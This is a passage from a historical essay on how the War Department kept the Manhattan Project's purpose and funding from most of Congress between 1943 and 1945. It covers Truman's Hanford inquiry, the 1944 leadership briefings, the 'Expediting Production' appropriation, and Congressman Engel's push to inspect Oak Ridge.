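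Hehmeyer worked in the office, but his testimony is weak evidence about 1943. He was speaking about 25 years later and did not claim to have worked on the Hanford complaint himself. Some of his information came from Frank McNaughton, a reporter for Time, who told him about tests at Alamogordo, New Mexico. The first bomb test there took place in July 1945, when Truman was already president. Hehmeyer stayed on the staff until 1946, so he could easily have misdated things he learned in 1945 to the time of the Hanford letter.

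He also had a theory about how the secret got out, which assumed that an agency requesting money for such a project would have to reveal its nature "to some extent" to the appropriations committees. But until early 1944 the Army mostly avoided this by using broad appropriations, and the off-the-record sessions Patterson described were with a House subcommittee, not the Senate committee.

Stimson telephoned Truman, and Marshall may also have visited him. If Marshall did, and if he used the word "atomic", Truman knew considerably more than the transcript suggests. But when Stimson called, Truman thought that Pasco and the unused plant in Minneapolis served the same purpose, which is hard to explain if he already knew that Pasco was for an atomic bomb.

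### The refused visit

In 1945, Patterson reminded Stimson that the committee had also decided "at one time" to visit Hanford, that the War Department had refused, and that Stimson had exchanged letters with the committee about it. Patterson gave no date. The telephone call of June 17, 1943, may have been part of the same dispute if the committee had already decided on the visit by then. If it decided later, the senators had returned to a subject Truman had promised to leave alone, and the War Department had to refuse them more firmly.

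Truman could also find out about the plant through Fred Canfil, an old wartime friend on the committee's payroll. The Harry S. Truman Library's index to Connelly's interviews has an entry for an investigation of Hanford by Canfil. Connelly told Hess that Canfil was "kind of an independent operator" who roamed around and never reported to him or to Fulton. When Canfil had "got his nose into something", he told Truman, who then asked Connelly to check the facts. Canfil resigned from the committee on January 31, 1944, so he probably looked into Hanford in 1943. If he did so after Stimson's call, Truman was less satisfied with Stimson's assurance than he sounded on the telephone.

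Truman gave up the chairmanship in 1944 after the Democrats nominated him for vice president. The committee never forced the War Department to explain Hanford.

### Why the refusals held

During the Civil War, a congressional committee had tried to supervise how the Union's generals fought. Truman knew this history well and, according to Connelly, did not want to repeat it. He would investigate how the country built its camps and weapons, but he left the running of the war to the generals. The construction costs of a secret weapons plant were the committee's business, but its military purpose was not. Truman left the plant alone because of that purpose, even though his staff had asked only about machinery.

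He and his staff were generally willing to challenge the armed services. Hehmeyer recalled with admiration how Fulton cross-examined General Somervell about Canol, a wartime oil pipeline, and got him to admit that the Army had been lax. When the committee drafted a report giving the monthly tonnage of American shipping lost to submarines, the Secretary of the Navy and his admirals objected that it would reveal secrets. The staff showed them that the figures came from Pic, a popular picture magazine. The committee had no comparable source for checking what Stimson said about Hanford.

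The committee was also unlikely to find an informant. The steel case had worked because an employee understood what his company was doing wrong and could show Irvin the records. Hanford's workers could report idle crews or expensive houses, but few knew enough about the plant to judge whether the Army was spending money on things it did not need. The committee liked to have direct evidence before it held a hearing. In his *Oral History Interview* with Fuchs, a Navy liaison officer named Tolan praised it for always avoiding "fishing expeditions". Without some help from the War Department, the committee could hardly have investigated Hanford any other way.

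The committee's usual threat, a public hearing and bad headlines for an agency that ignored its letters, did not work here either. Once Stimson had told Truman that the Hanford plant was secret, Truman could not credibly threaten a hearing that might have helped Germany. He could have subpoenaed DuPont, the contractor, much as his staff had done with the steel company, but DuPont would have gone straight to the War Department, and the dispute would have drawn attention to the plant.

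Truman's trust in Stimson made it easier for him to drop the inquiry. The committee depended on the War Department's cooperation in dozens of other cases, and Stimson had called him personally. Truman asked only for his assurance that the plant was all right. Asking Stimson was a reasonable way to find out whether the plant was really secret, but a poor way to find out whether the Army was spending the money well, because Stimson was responsible for the spending.

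The War Department had good reason to worry about leaks. Hehmeyer told Fuchs that the committee locked up its confidential files but did not keep them in a vault, and that "anyone could have walked in" to the Senate Office Building once the guards left a few weeks after Pearl Harbor. The staff worked in several rooms around the building, and reporters wandered in to chat. Leaks were rare, he said, but usually came from a senator. For closed sessions the committee made only one copy of the transcript, because if five or six people heard something, "even Senators", some of it would get out. The records of committees like this one also grew enormously between 1921 and 1946, which the National Archives attributes partly to their use of specialized staff. Fulton hired mainly people he knew or others recommended, and neither Hehmeyer nor Irvin mentioned a security clearance when describing how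 they got their jobs.

All of this was a reason to keep the secret from the committee's staff, but a much weaker reason to keep it from Truman, whom Stimson or Marshall could have briefed alone and without papers. They could also have let one trusted investigator check the cost of housing, roads and machinery without learning what the plant made. If Hehmeyer was right that the whole staff knew about the bomb, the staff kept the secret well, and the Army had less to fear from Congress than it thought.

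No law required Stimson to do either of these things. Congress had not designated a member or committee that the War Department had to inform about secret programs, and it had no procedure for settling disputes over access in private. President Polk had conceded a century earlier that a House inquiry into misused money could examine the executive's most closely held secrets. Truman might have argued that the Senate had the same right, but he would have needed some evidence of misuse and would probably have had to fight for access in public.

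The War Department also had little to lose by refusing Truman. His committee could investigate and publish reports, but it did not vote on the Army's money. The House Appropriations Committee did, and the War Department would soon have to ask it for more.

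## February to June 1944: seven legislators are told and the money is voted

General Groves allowed everyone on the project, from chemists to carpenters, to learn only what they needed for their own work. He named members of Congress among those the rule covered, according to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history by the National Counterintelligence Center. He could apply the rule to Congress as long as the project's money came from funds that the War Department already held.

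### Why the Army had to ask

By early 1944 those funds were no longer enough. The project's leaders expected to need at least $600 million for fiscal year 1945, which began on July 1, 1944. Some of their earlier money had been left over from other work. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, recorded in 1965, Groves recalled that the Army had a surplus in its construction funds and told a congressional committee that "we're going to switch this money around". The committee agreed. A surplus could help start the project but could hardly support it once spending reached $100 million a month by the middle of the year.

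Somebody would also have to run the plants after the war, and the National Counterintelligence Center lists the need to plan for this as another reason why keeping the project secret from Congress had become impractical.

New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson puts more weight on the fear of a German bomb. In *The Shadowy Story of Oppenheimer and Congress* (2024), a Times podcast episode about her research, she says that by 1944 Roosevelt and his top officials were growing very anxious that Germany might build one first. She cites a one-line note in which Roosevelt asked Bush, "do you have the money", but she does not date it, and Roosevelt could have asked that at almost any point after 1941.

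In 1944, Roosevelt told Stimson, Bush and General Marshall to brief the leaders of both parties in the House and the Senate because the project's cost had grown. Allied intelligence early that year still allowed for the possibility that German scientists were well advanced, but American officials had worried about this for years without going to Congress.

### The meeting in Rayburn's office

On February 18, 1944, the three men went to the office of Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House. John McCormack, the majority leader, and Joseph Martin, the Republican minority leader, joined them.

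Stimson went through the project's history, what it had cost so far and what it would cost to finish. Groves's 1962 memoir, in a passage reprinted in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010), adds that Stimson described the construction program and gave a rough completion date. Bush explained the science and how destructive the weapon was likely to be. Marshall explained how it fitted into the plans for winning the war.

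Edmondson's interviewer at Statecraft noted that Rayburn later said he had never heard of Bush before this meeting. Bush had directed the government's wartime research for years, but Rayburn knew neither him nor the science he was explaining. Rayburn came to rank Marshall with Robert E. Lee, and Edmondson thinks Marshall's presence made a great impression.

Bush did not mind that the legislators had relied on reputation. In a 1949 book that Pry quotes, he wrote that Congress had come to "throw billions into the race for the atomic bomb" because members trusted their leaders and the leaders trusted Stimson. He thought that judging whom to trust was a politician's most important skill, and that it let a small-town lawyer oversee the military without being a specialist.

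By every account the meeting went well for the War Department. Groves wrote that the three leaders approved "without reservation", agreed that the expense was justified and promised to do everything they could to get the money into the coming appropriations bill. Bush found the meeting "most reassuring" because the three were "exceedingly anxious to be of aid to the War Department".

They also agreed on how to get the money approved without scrutiny from other members. In Groves's account, the War Department would tell Rayburn in advance how it had worked its requests into the bill, and Rayburn would tell McCormack and Martin. The three would then tell a few Appropriations Committee members that they had discussed the matter with Stimson and Marshall and that nobody should question these items. Other members would hear only the most general reasons for the special treatment. Groves is not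 listed among those present on February 18, so he probably learned this second-hand, but he was spending the money and had good reason to know the arrangement.

This gave the three leaders a job that normally belonged to the House Appropriations Committee and its military subcommittee, which did most of the real scrutiny of Army spending. The committee's chairman, Clarence Cannon, was not at the meeting. The leaders assured the War Department that it would not have to explain anything further to his committee.

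### The Senate hears in June

The War Department waited more than three months before it told anyone in the Senate. In June, Stimson and Bush met four senators: Alben Barkley, the majority leader; Wallace White, the minority leader; Elmer Thomas of Oklahoma, who chaired the Appropriations subcommittee on the military; and Styles Bridges of New Hampshire, its senior Republican. This time the group included the people who handled the Army's money, perhaps because the bill was close to the Senate floor.

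Marshall was out of town for the Senate meeting, so Major General George Richards, the War Department's budget officer, took his place. Edmondson told Statecraft that Stimson, in his diary, sounded "almost gutted" about Marshall's absence. Pry mistakenly writes that Marshall briefed all seven legislators.

Thomas described the meeting in a memoir, *Forty Years a Legislator*, which Edmondson found at the Library of Congress while looking for an account by one of the legislators in the room. She had already had someone search folders of Rayburn's papers in Texas, without success. Thomas wrote that Barkley telephoned and told him to come to Barkley's office in an hour and not to tell anyone, even his own staff, where he was going.

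According to Edmondson's account of the memoir in The New York Times podcast, Stimson told the senators that the United States was working on a bomb that could do as much damage as 10,000 tons of any known explosive. He said the Germans were working on one too, and whichever side got it first would win the war. Thomas was stunned. He recalled that he had never heard of "fission" or "fusion" before that day.

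Thomas's account is probably more reliable about his astonishment than about the exact words he heard. His account uses the word "fusion", the process behind the hydrogen bomb, which became a public issue only after the war, so he may have mixed in things he learned later. The warning about Germany is easier to believe, since Stimson and his colleagues were saying much the same thing in private. None of the senators could have known that German scientists had made little progress.

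Stimson recalled that the four senators were "very much impressed" and promised to help, to "keep absolute silence" and to prevent any public discussion of what the money was for. The last promise was the most demanding, because they had to stop other senators from asking about the money as well as keep quiet themselves.

The accounts agree on the main facts and differ mostly in emphasis. Stimson, Bush and Groves wrote about how the legislators received the request and what they promised. Thomas remembered the size of the explosion. Rayburn, interviewed years later, talked about the people. Edmondson noticed that officials spoke respectfully of Congress as an equal branch of government in front of the legislators, but among themselves treated the briefings more as a chore they had to get through to obtain the money.

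### Seven or eight

The sources name only seven legislators who knew. Pry counts "just seven in all", and Edmondson speaks of a list of seven in the Times podcast. In her Statecraft interview, however, she says "seven or eight", and Statecraft itself puts the number at eight. The count of eight may include an Appropriations member whom Rayburn had asked to let the items through.

Seven legislators received the full briefings, a little over 1 percent of the 531 members of Congress. Four were Democrats and three were Republicans.

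More than seven legislators knew something about the project. Truman had known since the previous summer that the plant at Pasco was secret and unique, and the Appropriations members whom Rayburn warned would have known that some item in the bill had a hidden purpose. Pry is right to call it a myth that Congress played no part in the project. As an example of the myth, he cites a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article stating that "Congress was not informed".

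### The item in the bill

According to Edmondson, the Army bill included about $800 million for the project, or roughly $13 billion in today's money. This is consistent with the earlier figure of $600 million, which was a minimum. At $100 million a month, even $800 million would have lasted only from July 1944 to the end of February 1945, and Patterson was back before a House subcommittee asking for more in mid-February.

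The War Department put the money under "Expediting Production". Edmondson could not find the bill when she was writing her article, though a graduate student in London later sent it to her, so she worked from a report on the hearing. By her summary, the report said the item would speed munitions to the troops in Europe and make sure they had the most modern weapons. The report also covered the horses and donkeys the Army was going to use in Italy.

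Edmondson calls this description "a huge understatement". It was technically true, because an atomic bomb is a munition and the money did speed up its production. But an ordinary reader would have pictured shells and tanks, and the leaders who knew what the money was for had promised not to correct that impression.

In his National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview, Groves described a cruder way of hiding money. If an item was for $50 million, he said, the people drafting the bill would make it $55 million, with the understanding that the extra $5 million would go to the project. He seems to have meant this as an illustration rather than an account of a particular bill.

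Spending the extra $5 million on something outside the item's stated purpose would have broken the 1809 law. "Expediting Production" avoided that problem because its wording let Stimson choose the purposes. The explanation that came with the item misled Congress, but that explanation had no legal force.

Nobody in either chamber asked about it. Edmondson, who read the House and Senate floor debates, told Statecraft that members didn't question what was in the bill or complain that it was moving too fast. One senator objected to a provision he thought had nothing to do with military spending. The hearings had covered some fairly small matters, such as the training of cadets and the ratio of officers to maintenance staff in the air force.

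According to the Congressional Record (1944), 63 senators answered the roll call on June 21, when the Senate was considering H.R. 4967, the Army bill. Barkley, White and Thomas were present, Bridges was ill, and Truman was away on public business. Three of the senators present therefore knew about the bomb, and at least two of them had first heard of it less than three weeks before, unless someone had told them informally. The question was whether to cut one item from $1,800,217,000 to $1,799,000,000. This would save about $1.2 million on an item more than twice as large as the money for the bomb.

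Edmondson presented her findings as the solution to a mystery, and the historian Barton Bernstein has objected strongly. In a critique quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024), he writes that she "reported what has mostly been long known", made a number of errors and overlooked decades of scholarship. He is right about the central secret, because Groves had named "Expediting Production" in his 1962 memoir and explained that the War Department concealed its requests inside others. The more useful part of Edmondson's work is her congressional evidence, namely Thomas's account and the silence of the floor debates. She also cites the journalist Tim Weiner's view that this item was the start of the "black budget", spending whose amount or purpose the government hides from the public and most legislators.

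### What the committees heard

Groves said in 1965 that, apart from the selected few, members of Congress "didn't know anything about it". This is hard to reconcile with the February 1945 memo in which Patterson recorded that he and Marshall had mentioned the project to the House military subcommittee in closed sessions.

Both statements can be true, depending on how much the subcommittee heard. The best guide is a February 1945 session that Patterson described only two weeks later. He and General Richards went before the Deficiencies Subcommittee, which dealt with requests for extra money during the year. "Expediting Production" was short of funds, and they wanted to move money into it from other Army appropriations.

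The two men told the members that the Manhattan District project needed more money, that it was of "the most secret character", that the president had directed it and that it was of the greatest importance to winning the war. When the members asked about the cost, the men said the Army had spent $1.2 billion so far. They declined to answer several other questions. Patterson saw no sign of opposition.

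If the earlier sessions were like this one, the members knew the project's name, its importance and perhaps its cost, but not what it was for. Groves could then say they knew nothing about the bomb, and Patterson could say he had told them about the project. A billion dollars for something that would help win the war was a strong hint, and some members may have guessed that it was a weapon.

Because the witnesses spoke off the record, these sessions would not have appeared in the printed hearings, including the 649-page volume for fiscal 1945. Edmondson, or any other legislator who had not been in the room, could have read every page without finding any mention of the project. Patterson also mentioned only House subcommittees, so a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee could have gone through the whole war without hearing about the bomb in committee.

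Senator Millard Tydings of Maryland gave a different account in 1947, in a passage that Pry quotes. He said that Marshall came before the Appropriations Committee one day, asked for a billion dollars, and told the members not to ask what it was for because it was a military secret. According to Tydings, the committee replied by asking whether a billion would be enough.

Groves told a suspiciously similar story. He said that at his last hearing on ordinary Army construction, he had asked for a large reserve, and the chairman asked whether another billion dollars would be enough. The chairman offered it because the committee trusted Groves not to spend it unless he had to. Groves thought a lot of this money later reached the Manhattan District indirectly, but admitted he did not know.

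Tydings may have heard about that hearing and later associated it with Marshall and the bomb, or committees may have often said similar things during the war. He gave only the gist of what Marshall said, and he was speaking after Hiroshima had made the bomb public. Even if he was right, the committee learned that the Army had an expensive secret and chose not to ask what it was. That would lend some support to Walter Hehmeyer's belief that Truman had learned something from the Senate Appropriations Committee, but it would not show that Truman had heard of an atomic bomb there.

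### Rayburn and the reporter

According to Rayburn, the secret nearly got out through one of the men who had promised to keep it. Not long after the February meeting, he saw a congressman who had been there talking to a newspaper reporter, and concluded from the look on the congressman's face that he was giving away what they had discussed. Rayburn asked the reporter whether he was a good American and loved his country. The reporter said that of course he did. Rayburn told him not to print anything he had just heard, and the reporter never did.

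Edmondson recounts this in The New York Times podcast without naming the congressman. But the only members of Congress at the House meeting were Rayburn, McCormack and Martin, so if Rayburn remembered correctly, the leak came from either McCormack, the majority leader, or Martin, the minority leader. Rayburn may have misremembered. He told the story to a historian at his home in Texas many years later, and he could have been thinking of an Appropriations member who had heard about the project from one of the leaders.

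The reporter had reasons to keep quiet besides the Speaker's appeal. On June 28, 1943, the Office of Censorship had asked all American editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, and had given them a list of elements that included uranium and plutonium. The rules were voluntary, but editors and broadcasters usually followed them. The reporter would also have had only one source for an extraordinary story, as Edmondson pointed out to Statecraft.

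The system did not work perfectly. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, a Washington Post columnist reported in late 1943 that Truman and his colleagues would soon look into a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State. A Spokane newspaper ran the item the same day, and the wire services picked it up before the Office of Censorship got it withdrawn. Around the same time, several Tennessee papers quoted a general who said the Clinton Engineer Works was making a weapon that might end the war. Neither leak came from the seven legislators, who had yet to be briefed.

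### Whose consent it was

Congress legally agreed to pay for the bomb when both chambers passed the act, because its wording was broad enough to cover the project. The seven leaders' private approval added no legal authority, since an informal promise from a few legislators cannot change what an appropriation permits.

The leaders' approval could also arguably count as the approval of Congress in a looser sense. Their colleagues had chosen most of them to lead, and both parties took part. During the rest of 1944, according to the National Counterintelligence Center, most members accepted without protest their leaders' assurance that the work was secret and that the war effort needed the money. Busy legislators rely on a few trusted colleagues for most of what they vote on, and they had more reason to do so in wartime.

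But members could leave this decision to their leaders only if they knew there was one to make. Those who heard the assurances or sat in the closed sessions could at least have pressed for more information. The rest had a bill and a report that described an ordinary munitions program. They did not know that the bill funded a secret weapon, and the leaders had agreed to keep them from finding out.

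The seven legislators' consent was real but weak. They could have refused, and the project would then have had serious trouble finding money. But they heard the case only from the people running the project or responsible for it. Thomas had never heard of fission, and Rayburn had never heard of Bush. By the time Stimson came to them, the Army had already taken the land at Hanford and was building huge plants there and at Oak Ridge. Refusing would have meant abandoning those plants during what the officials described as a race with Germany that would decide the war.

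A few leaders agreed to fund the bomb, and the rest of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for. The leaders had enough information to decide whether they trusted Stimson, but not enough to judge whether $800 million was the right amount or whether the Army was spending it well. Under the arrangement Groves described, Rayburn would learn in advance where the money was in the bill, but the War Department did not have to report back to him on what the money had bought.

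## February to May 1945: a congressman's threat and the visit to Oak Ridge

The arrangement with Rayburn kept the bomb's money out of open debate for about a year. It worked only as long as the members who handled the Army's budget took their leaders' word for the project, and by early 1945 one of them would no longer do so. The best record of the dispute is the memo Patterson wrote to Stimson on Sunday, February 25, when he needed Stimson's decision by Tuesday night.

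### Moving the money

About two weeks earlier, Patterson and General Richards had asked the House Deficiencies Subcommittee to let the War Department move money into "Expediting Production". A transfer attracted less attention than a new appropriation because the Army's total stayed the same, and other members would see only a shift between broad Army headings. But the subcommittee could not authorize the transfer alone. The House was due to debate the subcommittee's report on Wednesday, February 28, and members could ask questions during the debate.

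The two men said the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, which was nearly two thirds of what the Army would spend by the end of 1945. Patterson did not record which other questions they had declined to answer.

The members raised no objection. Blocking the transfer would have denied funds to a project that had already cost a great deal. Rayburn and the other leaders had known that they were paying for a bomb, whereas the subcommittee knew the cost but had only the witnesses' word that the project was worth it.

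### Albert Engel

Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican, sat on a different House subcommittee, the one for military appropriations. The Congressional Record (1945) lists him among the House members who negotiated with the Senate over that year's bill for the War Department's civil functions. Edmondson told Statecraft that Engel's name kept appearing in Army records and that he would turn up at military sites around the country to look into waste. Engel paid for these trips himself, according to Senator Thomas's memoir.

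Engel's interest in waste may have been partly political. Statecraft's interviewer mentioned his press campaign against the lavish residence that Paul McNutt was building as high commissioner of the Philippines. McNutt was then testing support for a Democratic presidential run. But the Army could hardly dismiss Engel as a publicity seeker, because he helped decide its budget.

By Edmondson's account, Engel realized that something was going on at Oak Ridge because the Army repeatedly refused to let him in and would not say why. Patterson had talked him out of a visit in early 1944. Engel's subcommittee had heard a little about the project in closed sessions, so he may well have known that it existed and that the Army considered it important, but he could not have judged from that whether the Army was paying too much for houses.

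By February 1945 Engel had written to Stimson and complained to John Taber of New York, a fellow Republican on the Deficiencies Subcommittee. Taber told Patterson that Engel was very angry about the Army's refusal to give him any details and suggested that they all talk.

### The meeting in Taber's office

They met on Saturday, February 24. Patterson brought Groves and a civilian named Madigan. Richard Wigglesworth of Massachusetts, another Republican from Taber's subcommittee, joined Taber and Engel.

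When Engel brought up his letter to Stimson, Patterson replied that he had seen it and thought Engel had been indiscreet to dictate it to a stenographer. Patterson had some reason to worry, since most of the leaks that the project's security officers traced came from carelessness or ignorance, according to a history by the National Counterintelligence Center. But the history also describes a Soviet agent who had collected considerable technical information from the project's Chicago laboratory by April 1944. The Soviet government had therefore learned more about the work than Engel could by asking, even though he sat on the subcommittee that funded it.

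Patterson then reminded Engel that Stimson had discussed the project with the Speaker and the other leaders. Under the 1944 arrangement, which Engel's own party leader had agreed to, that was supposed to end the questions, but Engel kept asking.

Patterson described the project in general terms and told the three men that he did not know its nature himself. If that was true, he supervised "Expediting Production" but could judge the value of the work little better than Engel could. Otherwise, he was misleading three members of the committee that approved his department's funding. He asked them to rely on the people involved, saying that Bush and other highly qualified men backed the project, that the country's most capable industrial companies were the contractors, and that Groves spent all his time on it. Stimson had also appealed to the reputations of the people involved when he briefed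 the leaders in 1944, but he had told them what the money was for.

Engel answered that as a member of the Appropriations Committee he had a duty to ask what the War Department was spending public money on. He said he had "gone the limit" and would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

Patterson had stressed how important it was to avoid any public discussion of the project, which showed Engel how much leverage his threat gave him. Truman had dropped his question in 1943 as soon as Stimson told him that the Hanford plant was secret. Engel already knew that Oak Ridge was secret and was still threatening to go ahead four days before the House debate, so Patterson could not assume he was bluffing.

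Much of the conversation was about land, housing, roads and other ordinary facilities. Taber and Wigglesworth, whom Patterson found "most friendly", proposed a compromise in which the War Department would show Engel a rough breakdown of the cost to date, with separate figures for land, roads, housing and industrial facilities. Engel indicated this might be enough, although he still badly wanted to see the Tennessee site. Patterson promised only to consult Stimson.

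With the breakdown, Engel could have tested some of the rumors, for example by comparing the cost of housing a worker at Oak Ridge with the cost at another war plant. But most of the money was going into the factories, and he could not have judged from a single figure for industrial facilities whether the Army needed all of them. Patterson recommended showing him the paper, which was already in preparation, and predicted that it would satisfy him "for the time being".

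The Army could evidently compile such figures in a few days, and Stimson could have offered Truman something similar in 1943. The War Department considered sharing them only when refusing had become riskier.

Patterson also suggested that Stimson meet again with Rayburn and the other leaders, this time with the chairmen of the two Appropriations Committees, to discuss sending two senators and two representatives to the project's two main sites. The leaders would pick people of "outstanding discretion and reliability". This was a sensible way to protect the secret, but it favored members unlikely to ask awkward questions and did not guarantee Engel a place.

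### An afternoon on one letter

In the 1965 interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves described how he spent an afternoon in Stimson's office helping him deal with a congressman who had insisted on seeing Oak Ridge and threatened to make a speech about the "terrific waste" there. The interviewer asked whether this was Engel, and Groves said it was. Groves and Stimson spent much of the time drafting a letter. General Somervell had also come to see Stimson, but he left when Stimson shouted that Groves was more important. When Stimson's assistant Harvey Bundy suggested different wording, Stimson lost his temper and ordered him out of the room.

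Groves gave no date, but he said he became close to Stimson only around December 1944. The letter may therefore have been the answer to the one Engel had dictated. Groves thought it "worked beautifully in every way" but did not explain what it said. He also remembered Engel threatening to speak on the floor of the Senate, although Engel was in the House. Patterson wrote his memo the day after the meeting in Taber's office, so it is the better guide to what Engel threatened.

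### Byrnes's doubts

Roosevelt was also hearing doubts about the project from inside his administration. James Byrnes ran the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, which coordinated the war economy, and had such broad powers that some called him the "Assistant President". According to the Nuclear Museum, he helped oversee the bomb project and made sure it had the materials and money it needed. On March 3, a week after the meeting with Engel, Byrnes wrote to Roosevelt. *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945* (Bernstein, 1975) cites this message as evidence that Byrnes had recently suspected the project might be a "scientific boondoggle".

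Bernstein also describes Admiral William Leahy, a presidential adviser and expert on older explosives, who often said the bomb would not work. Leahy thought the scientists were duping the administration and squandering $2 billion.

Engel wanted to know whether the Army was overpaying for land and houses. Byrnes and Leahy doubted that the project would produce anything, a much bigger question about the money. The congressional committees could not raise that question because they did not know what the project was meant to produce. The seven leaders knew, but they had promised to keep it secret, so they could hardly consult a scientist of their own.

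### The visit

By April the War Department had accepted that it would have to let some congressmen in. Stimson and Groves made an appointment for April 13 with Rayburn and a few others to discuss the invitation, which Groves hoped would "quell" the Engel business. Roosevelt died on April 12, and the plan fell through for the moment.

Stimson had not wanted to go to Oak Ridge, according to Groves's interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. He went because he did not want to admit to the congressmen that he had never seen it. The staff built ramps to help him get around, which started a rumor that Roosevelt was coming, so Stimson must have made the trip before Roosevelt died. On the plane, Groves tried to explain atoms with some one-page drawings, but Stimson said he could not understand a word. He began to listen only when he recognized the Greek word for the sun in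 "helium".

In 1943 Stimson had assured Truman that he knew all about the plant at Pasco. Nearly two years later, Stimson saw the project's largest site for the first time and could not follow a simple account of the science. He was relying on Groves and Bush much as Truman had relied on him.

Edmondson told Statecraft that Roosevelt had personally approved a visit by Engel and a handful of other congressmen, and she thought Truman then had to approve it again. A group of House appropriators finally went in May, including Engel, who had been making the complaints. Patterson had proposed a larger trip that would have included senators and a second site.

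Most of the money had gone to Oak Ridge, so it was the right place to look for waste. The visitors could see how the Army housed its workers and whether crews were standing idle, but they could not learn from a tour, or from most employees, whether the country needed both an electromagnetic plant and a gaseous diffusion plant to separate uranium.

Edmondson could find no record of what Engel thought of Oak Ridge. Groves wrote that the congressmen were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money for the site, but Edmondson has learned to take some of Groves's claims "with a grain of salt". The story also closely resembles the ones Groves and Senator Tydings told about committees eager to give the Army a billion dollars.

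Groves's account could still be true. The site was enormous, and a guest who had just toured it might well ask the general in charge whether he had everything he needed. But a wasteful plant would have looked just as impressive as an efficient one. The secret lasted until August, so Engel evidently did not carry out his threat in public, which is stronger evidence that the visit helped. The tour may have satisfied him, or he may have decided that a public fight would hurt the war effort.

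### What an investigation would have rewarded

Officials also had to expect an investigation after the war, when they could no longer use secrecy to put Congress off. This could have made them more careful with money, or more eager to have a success to show for it.

Officials did make some effort to explain the project. The War Department prepared figures for Engel, and Stimson visited the largest site. Groves had already commissioned the project's classified history. The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents, quotes the history's aim of describing the work in terms "easily understood by the average reader". One chapter, in the volume "Auxiliary Activities", is titled "Legislative Contacts of Manhattan District". Groves may well have ordered the history because he expected hard questions, although he could have had other reasons. None of this is evidence that the Army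 spent less because Congress might ask questions.

The prospect of an investigation gave officials little reason to economize, because by the time investigators arrived, everyone would know whether the bomb had worked. Few people would care what a house at Oak Ridge had cost if the bomb had helped to end the war, and even a frugal project would have wasted most of its money if the bomb had failed. An official worried about his reputation would have done better to spend more to make success more likely.

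The same reasoning gave officials a motive to use the bomb. A weapon that ended the war would justify $2 billion far more easily than one that stayed in storage. Bernstein gives some support to the idea that the cost limited Truman's choices. He asks what political damage Truman might have suffered if Americans had learned that he had shared such an expensive weapon with the Soviet Union. But that argument is about sharing the bomb and does not show that anyone wanted to drop it to justify the expense.

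The order of events also suggests that money was not the main motive. In October 1942 Stimson told Groves to produce a bomb as early as possible "so as to bring the war to a conclusion", and to save even a single day if he could. The Army had committed only a small part of the eventual cost by then, and Engel's threat came more than two years later. Stimson later wrote that he never heard Roosevelt or any other responsible official suggest that the country should not use atomic energy in war.

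In September 1944 Roosevelt asked Bush whether the United States should use the bomb against Japan or test it at home and only threaten to use it. Bush said the question could wait, and Roosevelt agreed. Bernstein found no evidence that Roosevelt raised the question with Bush or Stimson again.

Bernstein argues that officials wanted above all to end the war quickly. They also hoped to impress the Soviet Union, and this secondary aim discouraged them from looking for alternatives to using the bomb. Fear of having to account for the money may have had a similar but probably smaller effect.

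### Which legislators knew what

Only the seven leaders briefed in 1944 are known to have been told before Hiroshima that the money was for a bomb. The others listed in the table knew less, or learned of the bomb only when Truman announced it.

| From | Legislators | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| June 17, 1943 | Harry Truman | The plant at Pasco was secret and had a unique purpose. One of his investigators later said that he also knew it was atomic. |
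| Early 1944 | Albert Engel | The Army would not let him inspect the project, despite stories of waste. |
| February 18, 1944 | Sam Rayburn, John McCormack, Joseph Martin | The project was building a bomb. They also heard its likely power, its cost and a rough completion date. |
| After February 18, 1944 | A few House Appropriations members | Under the plan Groves described, they should let certain items pass without questions. |
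| June 1944 | Alben Barkley, Wallace White, Elmer Thomas, Styles Bridges | The project was building a bomb of enormous power. |
| By February 1945, exact dates unknown | House military appropriations subcommittee | A secret project explained part of the Army's large requests. |
| Mid-February 1945 | House Deficiencies Subcommittee | The Manhattan District had spent $1.2 billion on a top-priority secret project. |
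| February 24, 1945 | Engel, John Taber, Richard Wigglesworth | Bush backed the project, Groves worked on it full-time and leading companies were the contractors. Patterson did not tell them its purpose. |
| May 1945 | Engel and other House appropriators | They had seen Oak Ridge. It is unclear whether anyone told them what it was for. |
| August 6, 1945 | The rest of Congress | Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. |

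## April 1945: how Truman learned of the bomb

Harry Truman became vice president on January 20, 1945, and nobody officially told him about the atomic bomb during his 82 days in the office. His predecessor, Henry Wallace, had known about it for more than three years. Wallace was present when Bush brought Roosevelt the British findings in October 1941, belonged to the small group that set policy for the project, and approved the plan for the big plants in December 1942.

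No law entitled Wallace or Truman to know about the bomb. Roosevelt had put Wallace in the policy group, and Truman did not take over that place when he became vice president. Roosevelt had changed running mates in 1944 under pressure from Democratic Party leaders, according to *Day 34 book excerpt American Arsenal* (2015), a blog's reprint of a passage from the book *American Arsenal*.

Many other people knew by then. Groves (1945) mentioned in *Atomic Fission Bombs*, an April 1945 report for Stimson, that Edward Stettinius had learned of the general situation soon after becoming Secretary of State in late 1944. Bernstein describes Roosevelt discussing the bomb that year with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr and with Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who had found out about it on his own. On March 9, 1945, Roosevelt told the Canadian prime minister that it was time to tell the Soviets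 how far the work had gone. As vice president, Truman presided over the Senate but did not know what the Army was building, although Senators Barkley, White, Thomas and Bridges did.

Roosevelt left no known explanation for not telling Truman about the bomb. He generally ignored Truman after the inauguration and told him little about foreign affairs, so the silence was probably part of a wider neglect.

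### What Roosevelt may have told him

Truman knew a little about the project before he became president, since Stimson had told him in 1943 that the plant near Pasco was secret and unique. The Nuclear Museum gives the standard account, that Truman first learned of the Manhattan Project after Roosevelt died. Bernstein writes more cautiously that Truman was "only dimly aware" of the project and did not know it was meant to produce an atomic bomb.

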